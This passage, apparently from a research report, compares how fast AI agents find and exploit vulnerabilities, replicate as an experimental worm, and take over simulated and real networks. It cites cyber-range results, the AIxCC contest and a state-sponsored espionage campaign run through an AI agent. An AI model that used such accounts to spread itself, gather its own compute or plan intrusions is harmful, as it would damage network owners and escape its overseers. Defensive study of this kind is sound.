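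Guan and colleagues attribute the slow pace to the hundreds of model calls needed to explore each target machine, plan the attack and write the code. In the earlier example, 300 calls of 500 tokens take 25 minutes at 100 tokens per second. At the 10 to 30 tokens per second that Yuan and colleagues measured for a small model on a busy server, the same calls take between 83 minutes and more than four hours. The worm also made about three attempts for every copy it managed to start, so it had to repeat much of this work.

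In two-thirds of the cases where the worm found the right weakness but could not exploit it, the model had picked a suitable technique but written faulty code. In another quarter, it could not find the vulnerable part of the system. A better programmer, human or AI, would have needed fewer attempts.

The Toronto worm's growth was roughly linear from the start, whereas Slammer and Code Red spread exponentially at first. Its growth then slowed as only the difficult machines remained. Its copies shared a limited pool of graphics processors, which may be one reason more copies did not speed it up. A network of 33 machines is also too small to show much exponential growth before the targets start to run out.

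### How far the five days can be trusted

The experimental setup made the worm look faster than it would be in practice. Every machine was vulnerable and could be reached from every other, and none ran antivirus software, EDR or an active firewall. On a real company network, the worm would have spent time on machines it could not break into, and its activity might have set off alerts. Guan and colleagues did not try to hide the worm, and they list several consistent patterns in its behaviour that monitoring software could look for.

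The shared processors may also have shortened the measured times. To run several tests in parallel, the researchers ran the model on a central pool of processors instead of on the machines the worm had taken over. An attacker who began with only one suitable processor could have faced a bottleneck. In a separate test with processors attached to the target machines, the worm set up both the model and a new copy of itself in 69 per cent of 32 attempts. It could therefore usually supply its own computing power, but the test did not measure how much longer the spread would have taken if the worm had relied on that power.

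However, the worm used a small 2025 model, and Guan and colleagues expect coding errors and delays to fall as models and hardware improve. If the model accounted for 98 per cent of the original running time, making it 11 times as fast would cut five days to about 13 hours, by the formula above. Code Red infected 359,000 computers in about that time. Fewer failed attempts would shorten the time further, but a worm that runs on captured company hardware can't simply switch to the fastest specialised chips.

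The comparison with Slammer also leaves out that the Toronto worm, though slow, kept finding different ways into different machines, which Slammer could not do. One of the planted weaknesses was the Windows file-sharing flaw that WannaCry exploited. On this network, WannaCry could have infected only the machines with that flaw, probably within seconds, and would then have stopped spreading.

A conventional worm with dozens of exploits would have spread further than WannaCry. Guan and colleagues accept that existing attack frameworks can try many exploits automatically, but they argue that turning one into a reliable worm would take a lot of engineering, especially to find and use configuration mistakes that differ from one machine to the next. Programmers have put in that kind of effort before, with Emotet and Nimda. If they did so again, the scripted worm would probably be faster than the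 agent on every machine whose weakness they had foreseen.

An agent may have a bigger advantage with new flaws. Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm could look up public information about them while running, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61 per cent. Mirai needed a programmer to add each new exploit.

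Guan and colleagues suggest that a worm of this type could start using a newly published flaw within hours. Their experiment supports only part of that claim, because for two of the three flaws the worm was given information that already included attack instructions, so someone else had done the slowest part. People with ordinary scanners have also acted quickly when a flaw was easy to test for, as they did with Log4Shell on the day it became public. For the two flaws with published instructions, the worm had to apply them to a particular machine without a programmer, and it failed in 12 of 40 attempts.

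## Do agents find flaws faster than scanners and fuzzers?

Google uses both a fuzzer and an AI agent to look for flaws in V8, the part of its Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The fuzzer starts on new code within a few hours, while the agent reads new code once a day. Even so, the agent found 45 vulnerabilities in the six months to September 2026 and the fuzzer found 37, according to Groß's *Fuzzers vs. AI* (2026). Each also found many that the other missed.

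People now use agents to find new flaws in code. They also use them to check running systems for publicly known weaknesses, a job that scanners already do.

### Known weaknesses in running systems

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) gave a GPT-4 agent 15 published flaws to exploit. The flaws were in real software, including website plugins and Python packages, which the researchers ran in an isolated environment. The agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws. Two free tools, the web scanner ZAP and the attack toolkit Metasploit, neither found nor exploited any.

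But the researchers gave the agent the public description of each flaw, which ZAP and Metasploit cannot read. Without the descriptions, the agent recognised the right flaw in five cases and exploited only one, while ZAP and Metasploit exploited none. Even this comparison favours the agent, because the researchers could not run ZAP and Metasploit on several of the fifteen flaws, which were in Python packages and other software the tools don't handle.

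| Tool | Description of the flaw | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 agent | yes | 13 of 15 |
| GPT-4 agent | no | 1 of 15 |
| ZAP and Metasploit | no | 0, with several not tried |

The dates of the flaws probably mattered too. Eleven of them became public between January and March 2024, shortly before the paper appeared in April. A scanner can't detect a flaw until someone has written a check for it. The agent could start from a paragraph describing the flaw in English, which gives it a real advantage, but only until that check exists.

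The experiment measured success and cost, but not time or false alarms. The 13 flaws counted as exploited are those for which at least one of five attempts worked. Single attempts succeeded 40 per cent of the time and cost $3.52 on average, or $8.80 per success. Fang and colleagues compared this with $25 for a human expert, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour, but they did not time anyone.

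With a description of the flaw, an average run took about 24 actions. If each action takes 20 seconds, trying one flaw on one system takes eight minutes. At $3.52 a run, trying it on 10,000 servers would cost $35,200, though model prices have changed since. GPT-4 is also far behind current models, so its single success without a description does not show what agents can find now.

### Known patterns in source code

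Static analysis tools check code without running it. Like scanners, most of them look for patterns that someone has written down. Bandit, for example, flags risky constructions in Python programs. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) compared tools of this type with agents that ran on open-source models on the researchers' own computers. The rule-based tools did better and were faster. They also return the same answer every time, which a language model may not.

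The researchers gave every agent the same general prompt, did not try to improve it, and left out the leading commercial models. Their result therefore applies to a company that wants to replace its analyser with a free model run on its own hardware, not to agents in general.

The way a test weighs false alarms can decide which tool wins. *RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark that includes rule-based analysers and commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6, uses a measure called F3:

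F3 = 10 × flaws found ÷ (10 × flaws found + 9 × flaws missed + false alarms)

*RealVuln*'s score counts one missed flaw as heavily as nine false alarms. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. A tool that finds 50 and raises 10 false alarms scores 0.52, while one that finds 80 and raises 320 false alarms scores 0.62, although four out of five of its alarms are false. That ranking might suit an organisation with people to read the alarms, but probably not a volunteer who maintains a small project alone. *RealVuln* also records what each model's scan costs, but even a cheap scan can produce alarms that take somebody days to read.

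### DARPA's two challenges

Fully automatic systems could find and repair new flaws before language models could help. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA from 2014 to 2016, teams built systems that found, exploited and patched flaws without human involvement. These systems used fuzzing and symbolic execution, a method that works out mathematically which input would lead a program down a given path. The target programs were simplified and ran on a computer architecture made for the contest, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper from the team that won DARPA's next contest.

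The AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025 and used real open-source software. The organisers planted flaws in the code, most of them new so that a model couldn't have memorised them. Entrants combined language models with fuzzers and static analysis. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final, where their systems ran for 143 hours without human help.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
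| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18, later revised to 25 |

The semifinal counts come from DARPA (2024). Those for the final come from *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, a page by ARPA-H, the American health research agency that co-sponsored the contest. The percentages for the final assume 63 planted flaws, but DARPA's slides for the results ceremony, *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, give the total as 70, which lowers the percentages to 77 and 61 per cent. The revised count of real flaws comes from *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of the final.

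Zhang and colleagues also tested ordinary fuzzing, with no language model, on the planted flaws. The fuzzer had 16 processor cores for up to six hours at each entry point, where a test program feeds input into the code. Over three runs it found 34 of the 63 flaws. The finalists had comparable time, since *ATLANTIS* gives limits of six and twelve hours per challenge.

Fuzzing found 30 of 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of 23 in Java programs. Six of the seven finalists each found between 7 and 16 of the 29 flaws that fuzzing missed, and together they found 22.

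Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in challenges that told the system which code had just changed, so a model could read the change and work out what input would cause trouble. Others lay behind a check that random input almost never passes. For example, if a program accepts only compressed files, it rejects nearly every file the fuzzer randomly changes, so the fuzzer never reaches the faulty code. A model can read how the format works and write a short script that produces valid files. Neither the models nor the fuzzer found the flaws where the input had to go through several steps of encryption. The models failed there because small errors in their reasoning added up.

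The 34 flaws are weaker evidence of how many flaws fuzzing would find elsewhere, because the organisers made many of the flaws in three C projects easy to find to test patching. The competitors also missed flaws that fuzzing could find, mostly for mundane reasons. For example, one project needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably brought down two teams' systems partway through the final. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that reliably applied standard techniques, including a basic patching agent, would have finished in the top three.

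### What the final cost, and how long it took

In the final, the systems took an average of 45 minutes to patch a flaw, according to DARPA's slides. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, reports that its system scored within five minutes of starting a task. No human team attempted the same tasks, so these times don't show whether the systems were faster than human experts.

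DARPA put the average cost of a successful task at $152 and compared it with bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws and which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a task could be a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, a verdict on an alert from another tool, or a report combining these, and several teams could succeed at the same task. The seven teams together spent $359,000 on computing and models, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws they found. That money also covered the patches and the real flaws, but not the engineers who had spent up to two years building the systems.

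Language models accounted for $82,000 of the total, less than a quarter. The rest went on computing power, which the fuzzers also needed.

A quick patch can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues had experts review patches that two general coding agents had written and that had passed every automatic test. The experts found that 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code and 26 of 57 from the other agent either failed to fix the flaw properly or damaged something else. Some stopped the crash but left its cause in place. The two highest-scoring teams did better, but about 16 to 21 per cent of their patches were still wrong. A maintainer who receives a patch after 45 minutes therefore still has to check it.

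After the contest, DARPA offered the finalists further payments for work on important open-source packages, and by March 2026 their systems had found 83 more flaws, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

### Flaws that years of fuzzing missed

In 2024, Google's Big Sleep agent found a previously unknown flaw in the database program SQLite, and Google's researchers could not find it by traditional fuzzing, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed*. Other flaws have gone undetected through years of fuzzing. Google's free OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes about a thousand open-source projects, and a flaw that it misses for years is evidently hard for a fuzzer to find.

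In 2026, agents found many flaws in software that people had tested for years. The table gives four results.

| System | Software searched | Found | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | OpenBSD, an operating system | a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings | under $20,000 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | FFmpeg, a video library | a 16-year-old flaw and several others | about $10,000 |
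| Revelio | nine projects | 19 flaws in files already fuzzed | about $300 |
| Unreleased OpenAI model | the Linux kernel | 948 flaws | $1.2 million |

The first two are from Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's account of its own model. They write that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed the FFmpeg flaw. Only a video file with a very unusual structure triggers it, which may be why random changes to ordinary files never exposed it. *Revelio*, an agent system, ran on two smaller Claude models and cost $18 to $46 per project.

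The Linux result is from OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*. Each of the 948 flaws lets someone with an ordinary account take control of the whole machine. The agents found and confirmed them in a single run and generated patches. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at roughly $1,280 per flaw.

These results are strong evidence that agents find flaws that other methods miss, but much weaker evidence that they find flaws faster. The 27 years in the OpenBSD case is the age of the flaw, not the time fuzzers spent looking for it. Comparing the methods on old software is also unfair to fuzzers, because the flaws they found earlier have been fixed and no longer count, leaving only those they missed. To know whether $1.2 million finds more flaws when spent on agents, one would have to spend the same sum on fuzzing the same version of Linux,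 ideally starting both methods on code that neither had searched.

The cost of a single successful run can also be misleading. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but it was one of a thousand. Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the cost of the search is closer to $20,000. Similarly, if each run took an hour, finding the flaw would take a thousand hours of agent work, although a company with enough computing power could do all the runs at once and finish in an hour.

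Searching code suits slow agents for this reason. An intruder's next step often depends on the last one, but one file can usually be searched without waiting for another. Anthropic's researchers told each copy of the agent to concentrate on a different file. The security company AISLE went further in *System Over Model* and gave a small, cheap model every file separately. Each took about 60 seconds, and with 100 running at once the scan covered a thousand files in ten minutes:

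1,000 files ÷ 100 at a time × 60 seconds = 600 seconds

This included a first check of the results but not proof that each flaw was real. A fuzzer can also run on many processors at once, so parallel work alone does not give agents the advantage. But working in parallel makes the delay per decision, which badly slowed the Toronto worm, matter much less here.

Better models have quickly expanded what agents can find and exploit. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview made one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points in OSS-Fuzz projects. It produced nearly 600 crashes in the two least serious of five categories, while two earlier models produced roughly 250 to 275 each. It also took full control of ten fully patched programs, which neither earlier model did. But it produced no crash at more than nine in ten entry points.

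Agents have also let more people search for flaws. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience, describes using two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin that more than 40,000 sites use, which took six hours. An expert might have found it sooner, but Otto could not have found it without the models.

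### The same code over the same six months

Google's comparison on V8 avoids the problem with old software because both tools look for flaws in newly added code. The agent, an automatic version of Big Sleep, reads each day's changes and writes a test that triggers any suspected flaw. The fuzzer, Fuzzilli, continuously generates JavaScript programs and runs them to see whether V8 fails.

The winner changes with the method of counting:

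| What Groß counted | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Vulnerabilities that developers acted on | 45 | 37 |

Big Sleep's lead disappeared in the second row because many of its early reports concerned configuration faults with little effect on security. Most of Fuzzilli's total then disappeared because it often reported one flaw several times when the crashes looked slightly different. The last row leaves out known duplicates and behaviour that V8's developers had intended, and it requires at least one fix. It is the best of the three measures, but the difference between 45 and 37 is too small to show that either method is better.

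Groß searched Google's bug records and found that 25 per cent of the flaws appeared on both lists. That figure is probably too low, because once a developer has fixed a flaw reported by one tool, the other can no longer find it. Groß therefore ran separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 and found an overlap of about 60 per cent. On either estimate, dropping one of the tools would have left a substantial number of flaws undiscovered.

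The fuzzer has a head start of up to a day, so it should get the credit for many of the flaws that both tools could find quickly. This makes Big Sleep's total more impressive. But Groß reports only when each tool starts on new code, not how long it then takes to find a flaw, so the comparison does not show which tool searches faster. It also does not show which costs less, because Google has not tuned either system to keep costs down.

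V8 is an unusually hard test for an agent because Fuzzilli was built for JavaScript engines and Google has fuzzed V8 for years. A project that uses a general-purpose fuzzer, or no fuzzer, might gain more from an agent.

### Checking what the agents find

A fast search is of little use if most of its findings are wrong. The flaws in Anthropic's account were mostly memory-handling errors, which software can confirm by running the program and detecting the invalid access. With that check, all 112 bugs that an earlier Claude model reported in Firefox proved real. Many other flaws, such as a page that shows one customer's records to another, have no equally reliable test, because recognising them requires knowing what the program is meant to do.

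Rating a flaw's severity also takes judgement. Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating on 89 per cent of them. That is good agreement, but Anthropic chose to have people review every report before sending it out, which limits how fast it can report flaws.

Less selective systems produce many more findings to check. In a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, thousands of raw AI findings yielded 99 reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

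Mitchell reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (2026) that the company Echo ran three leading models on the same three projects with the same instructions. The models produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential issues by removing repeats, false alarms and findings in code that an attacker could not reach. Only one of these issues was found by all three models, and 100 came from a single model.

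Such a small overlap suggests that each search found only some of the flaws. Ecologists use the same reasoning when they mark and release fish, find few marked ones in a second catch, and infer that the lake holds many more. The inference is weaker for software because the models may be good at finding different kinds of flaw. Either way, a clean result from one model gives little reassurance, and running several produces more findings for someone to check.

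### Agents that build and direct fuzzers

Agents and conventional tools can share this work. A scanner or static analyser can go through all the code quickly and with little compute, and a model can examine only the alerts. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) deals with this arrangement. It saves model time and cuts false alarms, but it can't find flaws for which the scanner raised no alert.

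With fuzzers, the model can instead come first, by writing the entry points that determine which parts of a program the fuzzer can test. In 2024, Google used a language model to write new entry points, and an ordinary fuzzer then used them to find a flaw that had probably existed for two decades. Google believed that the entry points people had written could not have exposed it.

Two years later, *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) described how engineers at Trail of Bits had an OpenAI model build an entire fuzzing lab for zlib, a widely used compression library, covering dozens of entry points and several versions of the program. OpenAI, its partner in the project, says the company estimated that its engineers would ordinarily have needed at least several weeks. Both had an interest in a good result, and nobody built a second lab by hand to test the estimate. But the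 comparison is sensible, because people used to do this work. The fuzzers start weeks earlier, though they run no faster than before.

*FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a system in which agents pick out suspicious places in the code and fuzzers then test them. The system found 36 of 40 flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge final. If these are the final's 40 flaws in C, fuzzing alone had found 30. The system also found 41 new vulnerabilities in 19 projects that OSS-Fuzz already covered. By the time the paper appeared, maintainers had confirmed 26 of them and fixed 23.

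## How long do agents take to work through a whole network?

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the research section of a simulated company network in all twelve attempts, without human help. The median attempt took 15.4 hours. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that built the network, had expected it to hold out for much longer. The Slammer worm infected most of the internet's vulnerable machines in ten minutes, but they all had the same flaw, whereas the agent had to find its own way from one computer to the next.

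### Many steps, each depending on the last

Taking over a network is harder to divide among copies of an agent than searching code for flaws. The first computer an intruder reaches rarely holds anything valuable, but it may hold a password that works on a second, which may be the only machine connected to a third. The intruder has to keep track of everything found so far and recognise, perhaps hours later, where it is useful.

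Small mistakes also matter more in a long chain. If an agent completes each step with probability *p*, and a single failure ends the attempt, its chance of completing *n* steps is pⁿ. For an attack of 32 steps:

- 90 per cent reliability at each step gives a 3 per cent chance of finishing
- 96.3 per cent gives 30 per cent
- 98.4 per cent gives 60 per cent

Raising the success rate of each step by two percentage points can therefore double the overall success rate. The formula is only a rough guide, because real agents can retry a failed step and some steps are much harder than others.

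### A 32-step attack with nobody defending

AISI tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attack and defence. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers in four subnetworks and takes 32 steps to attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

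The average of 22 includes the three complete runs, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps:

(10 × 22 − 3 × 32) ÷ 7 ≈ 18

If every step had been equally hard, the formula above would put that figure at about 12. The model probably got through the early steps fairly reliably and then got stuck on a few difficult ones.

AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack, but it did not publish how long the model took. It capped each attempt at 100 million tokens and set no time limit. The network had no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would normally set off an alert.

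Hutchins saw this result as a reason for doubt. On MalwareTech, he put the cost of each attempt at $2,500 to $12,500, or roughly $8,000 to $42,000 per success, and argued that an attacker could easily hire several people for that. His range assumes the full price for every token, but agents reread the same conversation at each turn, and providers usually charge much less for text they have already processed. AISI later reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that an attempt with the same 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either of two older Claude models. Mythos Preview costs more per token than those models, but Hutchins's figures are probably still several times too high.

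Open-weight models cost even less, at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, but neither performed as well as the leading models of the time. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps, then stalled before completing the attack.

Success rates soon rose. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a range with industrial equipment that the earlier version had failed to complete. AISI then built harder networks, and Zero Energy is the hardest of them.

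| Range | Model | Successful attempts | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | not published |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not published |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | not published |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | not published |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that ran to completion | 42.6 hours |
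| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours |

### Fifteen hours on a hardened network

Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research sections are managed separately, and it follows many recommended practices, such as giving administrators a dedicated computer for their work. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted route for an attacker. The agents started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to obtain the main administrator's credentials for the research section.

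*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with a median of $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model needed a little over a third of the time and money. If the two cost about the same per token, it was faster mainly because it used fewer tokens, not because it generated them more quickly.

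The model must have read most of those tokens rather than written them. It used 73.1 million tokens in 15.4 hours, or about 1,300 a second, while Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra writing 58 to 79 a second. If GPT-6.2 Astra writes at a similar speed, and only one copy was writing at a time, the model read more than nine-tenths of the total. At the same overall rate, using 100 million tokens on The Last Ones would take about 21 hours, close to the 20 hours that AISI estimates for a person. This is a guess about one model from the speed of another, and Mythos Preview could have been much faster or slower.

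Carrying out the steps accounts for little of the time. An agent that knew the route in advance and took 20 seconds for each action could complete 32 steps in 11 minutes. At that pace, 15.4 hours would allow almost 2,800 actions. The agents on Zero Energy spent their time working out what to do. They formed theories about the protected services, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not observed this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

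Luck also plays a large part in a search like this. The fastest of the twelve attempts took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An attacker who ran twelve copies at once could hope for a first success after about five hours, at a total cost of no more than about $2,000 (12 × $168). Running copies in parallel can shorten the time to a first success even when each step depends on the one before, because only one copy has to finish. But twelve intruders would be easier to detect than one, and nobody was monitoring Zero Energy's network for intruders.

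The range ran automatic endpoint protection but had no SOC, and neither people nor AI responded to incidents. AISI had also switched off the models' own cyber safeguards, along with a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, which did not work well on the simulated machines. AISI had intended the models to break into the outer computers before reaching internal services, but a mistake in the router's settings let them skip that step. The 15 hours might therefore understate how long this network would really take. A defender who spotted the agent would also have had hours to act.

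Alias Robotics, a security company, has tested attacking agents against AI defenders on cyber ranges. It reports that the attackers took over every undefended network but succeeded in only 0 to 55 per cent of attempts when defenders were present. Elsewhere, the company's researchers have described 0 to 55 per cent as the reduction in the success rate, which would be a much weaker result. Neither version measures how long the attacks take.

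Success on Zero Energy also doesn't mean that these models can break into every system. GPT-6 Astra failed to solve most of the medium and hard challenges in a separate set of tests on real software and hardware, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

### Agents and professionals on a live network

AISI's figure of 20 hours for a person is an estimate, whereas *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) had agents and people do the same work. The study recruited ten professional penetration testers, whom organisations pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. They worked on a large university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines in everyday use. Each tester had a student-level account and looked for serious weaknesses anywhere on the network, so the study tested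 the ability to search widely more than the ability to follow one long chain of attack steps.

Lin and colleagues also built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other copies of a model that investigate different machines at the same time. A separate module checks each finding before submission. The professionals worked for up to ten hours over four days. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

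| Tester | Time | Findings submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | up to 10 hours | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 10 hours | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 10 hours | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | under 20 minutes | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | up to 10 hours | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals. The score gave points for severity and technical difficulty, with extra credit for exploiting a weakness rather than only confirming it. Rewarding difficulty was unusual, because professional testers normally prioritise weaknesses that are easy to exploit. Ranked by number of valid findings, ARTEMIS would have come third, because another professional found 13, mostly simpler ones.

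ARTEMIS also raised more false alarms than the professionals. Two of the better version's 11 findings were wrong, as were five of the other version's. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no wrong findings. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that a default password had worked when the website had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once.

ARTEMIS was not especially fast. If both used the full ten hours, its better version produced a valid finding every 67 minutes and the best professional produced one every 46 minutes, though that professional had studied the public part of the network beforehand. ARTEMIS also usually left longer gaps between submissions than people did. But after eight and a half hours, only ARTEMIS was still submitting valid findings, according to Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents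 and Human Professionals*, an account by a company whose researchers took part in the study. ARTEMIS could also follow several leads at once, about three on average and at most eight, whereas one professional noted a vulnerable server that others reported but never went back to it.

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, reached four valid findings in under 20 minutes, a far higher hourly rate than any other participant's, and then reported that it was finished. The simpler agents in the study mostly reported weaknesses that a scanner would find, then lost track of the wider task. A short running time can therefore mean either that an agent worked quickly or that it stopped early.

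Lin and colleagues compare a cost of $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional. But the cheap version was the one with GPT-5, which outscored only half of the professionals. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. A comparison by valid finding is more useful, assuming that the agents' costs were spread evenly over their 16 hours and that each professional worked for ten:

- ARTEMIS with GPT-5: $182 ÷ 6 ≈ $30
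- ARTEMIS with several models: $590 ÷ 9 ≈ $66
- ten professionals: $6,000 ÷ 69 ≈ $87

The dollar figure for the agents excludes the people who watched them. A member of the research team followed every session and could stop it, and someone from the university's IT department monitored the network. The professionals' average covers a wide range, from about $46 to $200.

The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would otherwise have blocked. Ten hours is also short for this work, which usually takes one or two weeks. The models date from 2025, and the newest ones would probably do better. With only ten people and one run of each version of ARTEMIS, Lin and colleagues could not tell whether the differences in rank were due to chance.

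### What the surrounding software contributes

GPT-5 scored 53.2 inside ARTEMIS, 38.6 inside Codex and 19.4 inside a third agent, CyAgent. On a standard set of short hacking puzzles, however, ARTEMIS barely beat CyAgent with the same model, scoring 48.6 per cent against 45.9. ARTEMIS's supervision and note-keeping seem to help mainly with long jobs on large networks, where an agent has to remember what it has found and return to it.

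*On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-Host Network Attacks* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes Incalmo, a system that leaves less of the work to the model. The model plans an attack as a series of broad tasks, and other software turns each task into commands. Incalmo succeeded in 37 of 40 test environments. But when Lin and colleagues ran it with GPT-5 on the university network, it stalled while still exploring and found nothing. They blame its rigid task structure. The trial was a little unfair to Incalmo, because it could accept only a list of targets, not the full instructions most of the others received.

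Structure of this kind can make an agent more reliable on networks like those its designers had in mind. It also brings back a weakness of conventional automation, which is that the designers have to foresee what the system will encounter. GPT-5 did better with more freedom on the university's network, which mixed Unix machines, connected devices and a few Windows computers.

### Would a script be quicker?

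Conventional software can also link the steps of an attack. MITRE Caldera, a free tool from an American non-profit research organisation, carries out known attack techniques so that defenders can check whether their alarms go off. It uses planning rules to select the next step, and it can reuse a password found in one step in a later one. Companies also sell automated penetration-testing products that work through a customer's network in a similar way. These tools are much more comparable to an agent than a worm like Slammer is.

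Even these may be more than an attacker needs if Hutchins is right that a simple script could get through most networks. He points out that many companies use the same local administrator password on every machine and let IT staff log in to ordinary computers with powerful accounts, but he gives no results from such a script.

NotPetya supports him, since it moved through company networks without a person or a model choosing its steps. Some of the evidence from the university also supports him. All ten professionals found at least one weakness that gave them administrator-level or system-level access to a machine. Most of them found the same two weaknesses, and an intruder may need only one. But the study did not require anyone to take control of the whole network, which takes more than access to one machine.

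The other weaknesses were much more varied. The professionals found 49 in total, most of which were found by only one or two people. All the testers used automatic tools, but the weaker ones trusted the output too readily, while the best two followed it up by hand. The university was already running monthly checks with Qualys, a commercial vulnerability scanner. Some of the 49 may already have been on the scanner's list awaiting repair, but regular scanning had still left plenty for people and agents to find.

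Hutchins's claim is harder to defend for Zero Energy, because a script could have followed the route only if its author had already known the techniques that the models had to work out. But his claim is about most networks, and most are less carefully protected. Zero Energy was also small and entirely on the company's own premises, with no real users and none of the old, forgotten systems that build up in a real organisation. A script might succeed quickly on many ordinary networks but fail on one like this, where an agent takes 15 hours.

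No head-to-head timing shows whether agents are faster than conventional automation. Lin and colleagues compared agents with people and included no scripted attack tool, while AISI compared its models with one another. Testing Hutchins's claim would require running a script, a tool such as Caldera and an agent on the same ordinary company networks, none of which the script's author had seen.

The result would also depend on whether the clock included the time spent writing the script. Let *W* be the hours needed to write it, *s* the hours it then takes on each network and *a* the hours an agent takes. For *n* networks on which both succeed, the script needs less time in total when

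W + n × s < n × a, or n > W ÷ (a − s)

If the script takes 400 hours to write and ten minutes to run on each network, and the agent takes 15 hours per network, the script takes less total time from the 27th network onwards. An espionage group with a single target would do better with the agent, while a ransomware gang that attacks hundreds of companies would do better with the script if those companies are similar. The gang could also have an agent work out the route on the first network and save it as a script for the rest.

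## How fast have agents been in real attacks?

Real attacks are harder to time than tests because nobody is timing them from the start, so investigators work out the timing from whatever evidence they can see. Anthropic had records of how attackers used its own model. Unit 42 read one attacker's files because an agent had put them on the open internet by mistake, and another attacker described the AI tools to Unit 42 during ransom negotiations. In October 2026, a researcher watched a third attacker through control panels that hackers had left unlocked.

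### Thirty espionage targets and a corrected figure

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its Claude Code agent. It spent ten days tracing the activity and concluded, with high confidence, that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempts on roughly 30 organisations, of which a "handful" succeeded. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

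People chose the targets and built the software that gave Claude its tasks. Claude then mapped each network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it took. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion, for example to approve the move from looking around to breaking in.

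Anthropic gives typical times for two stages:

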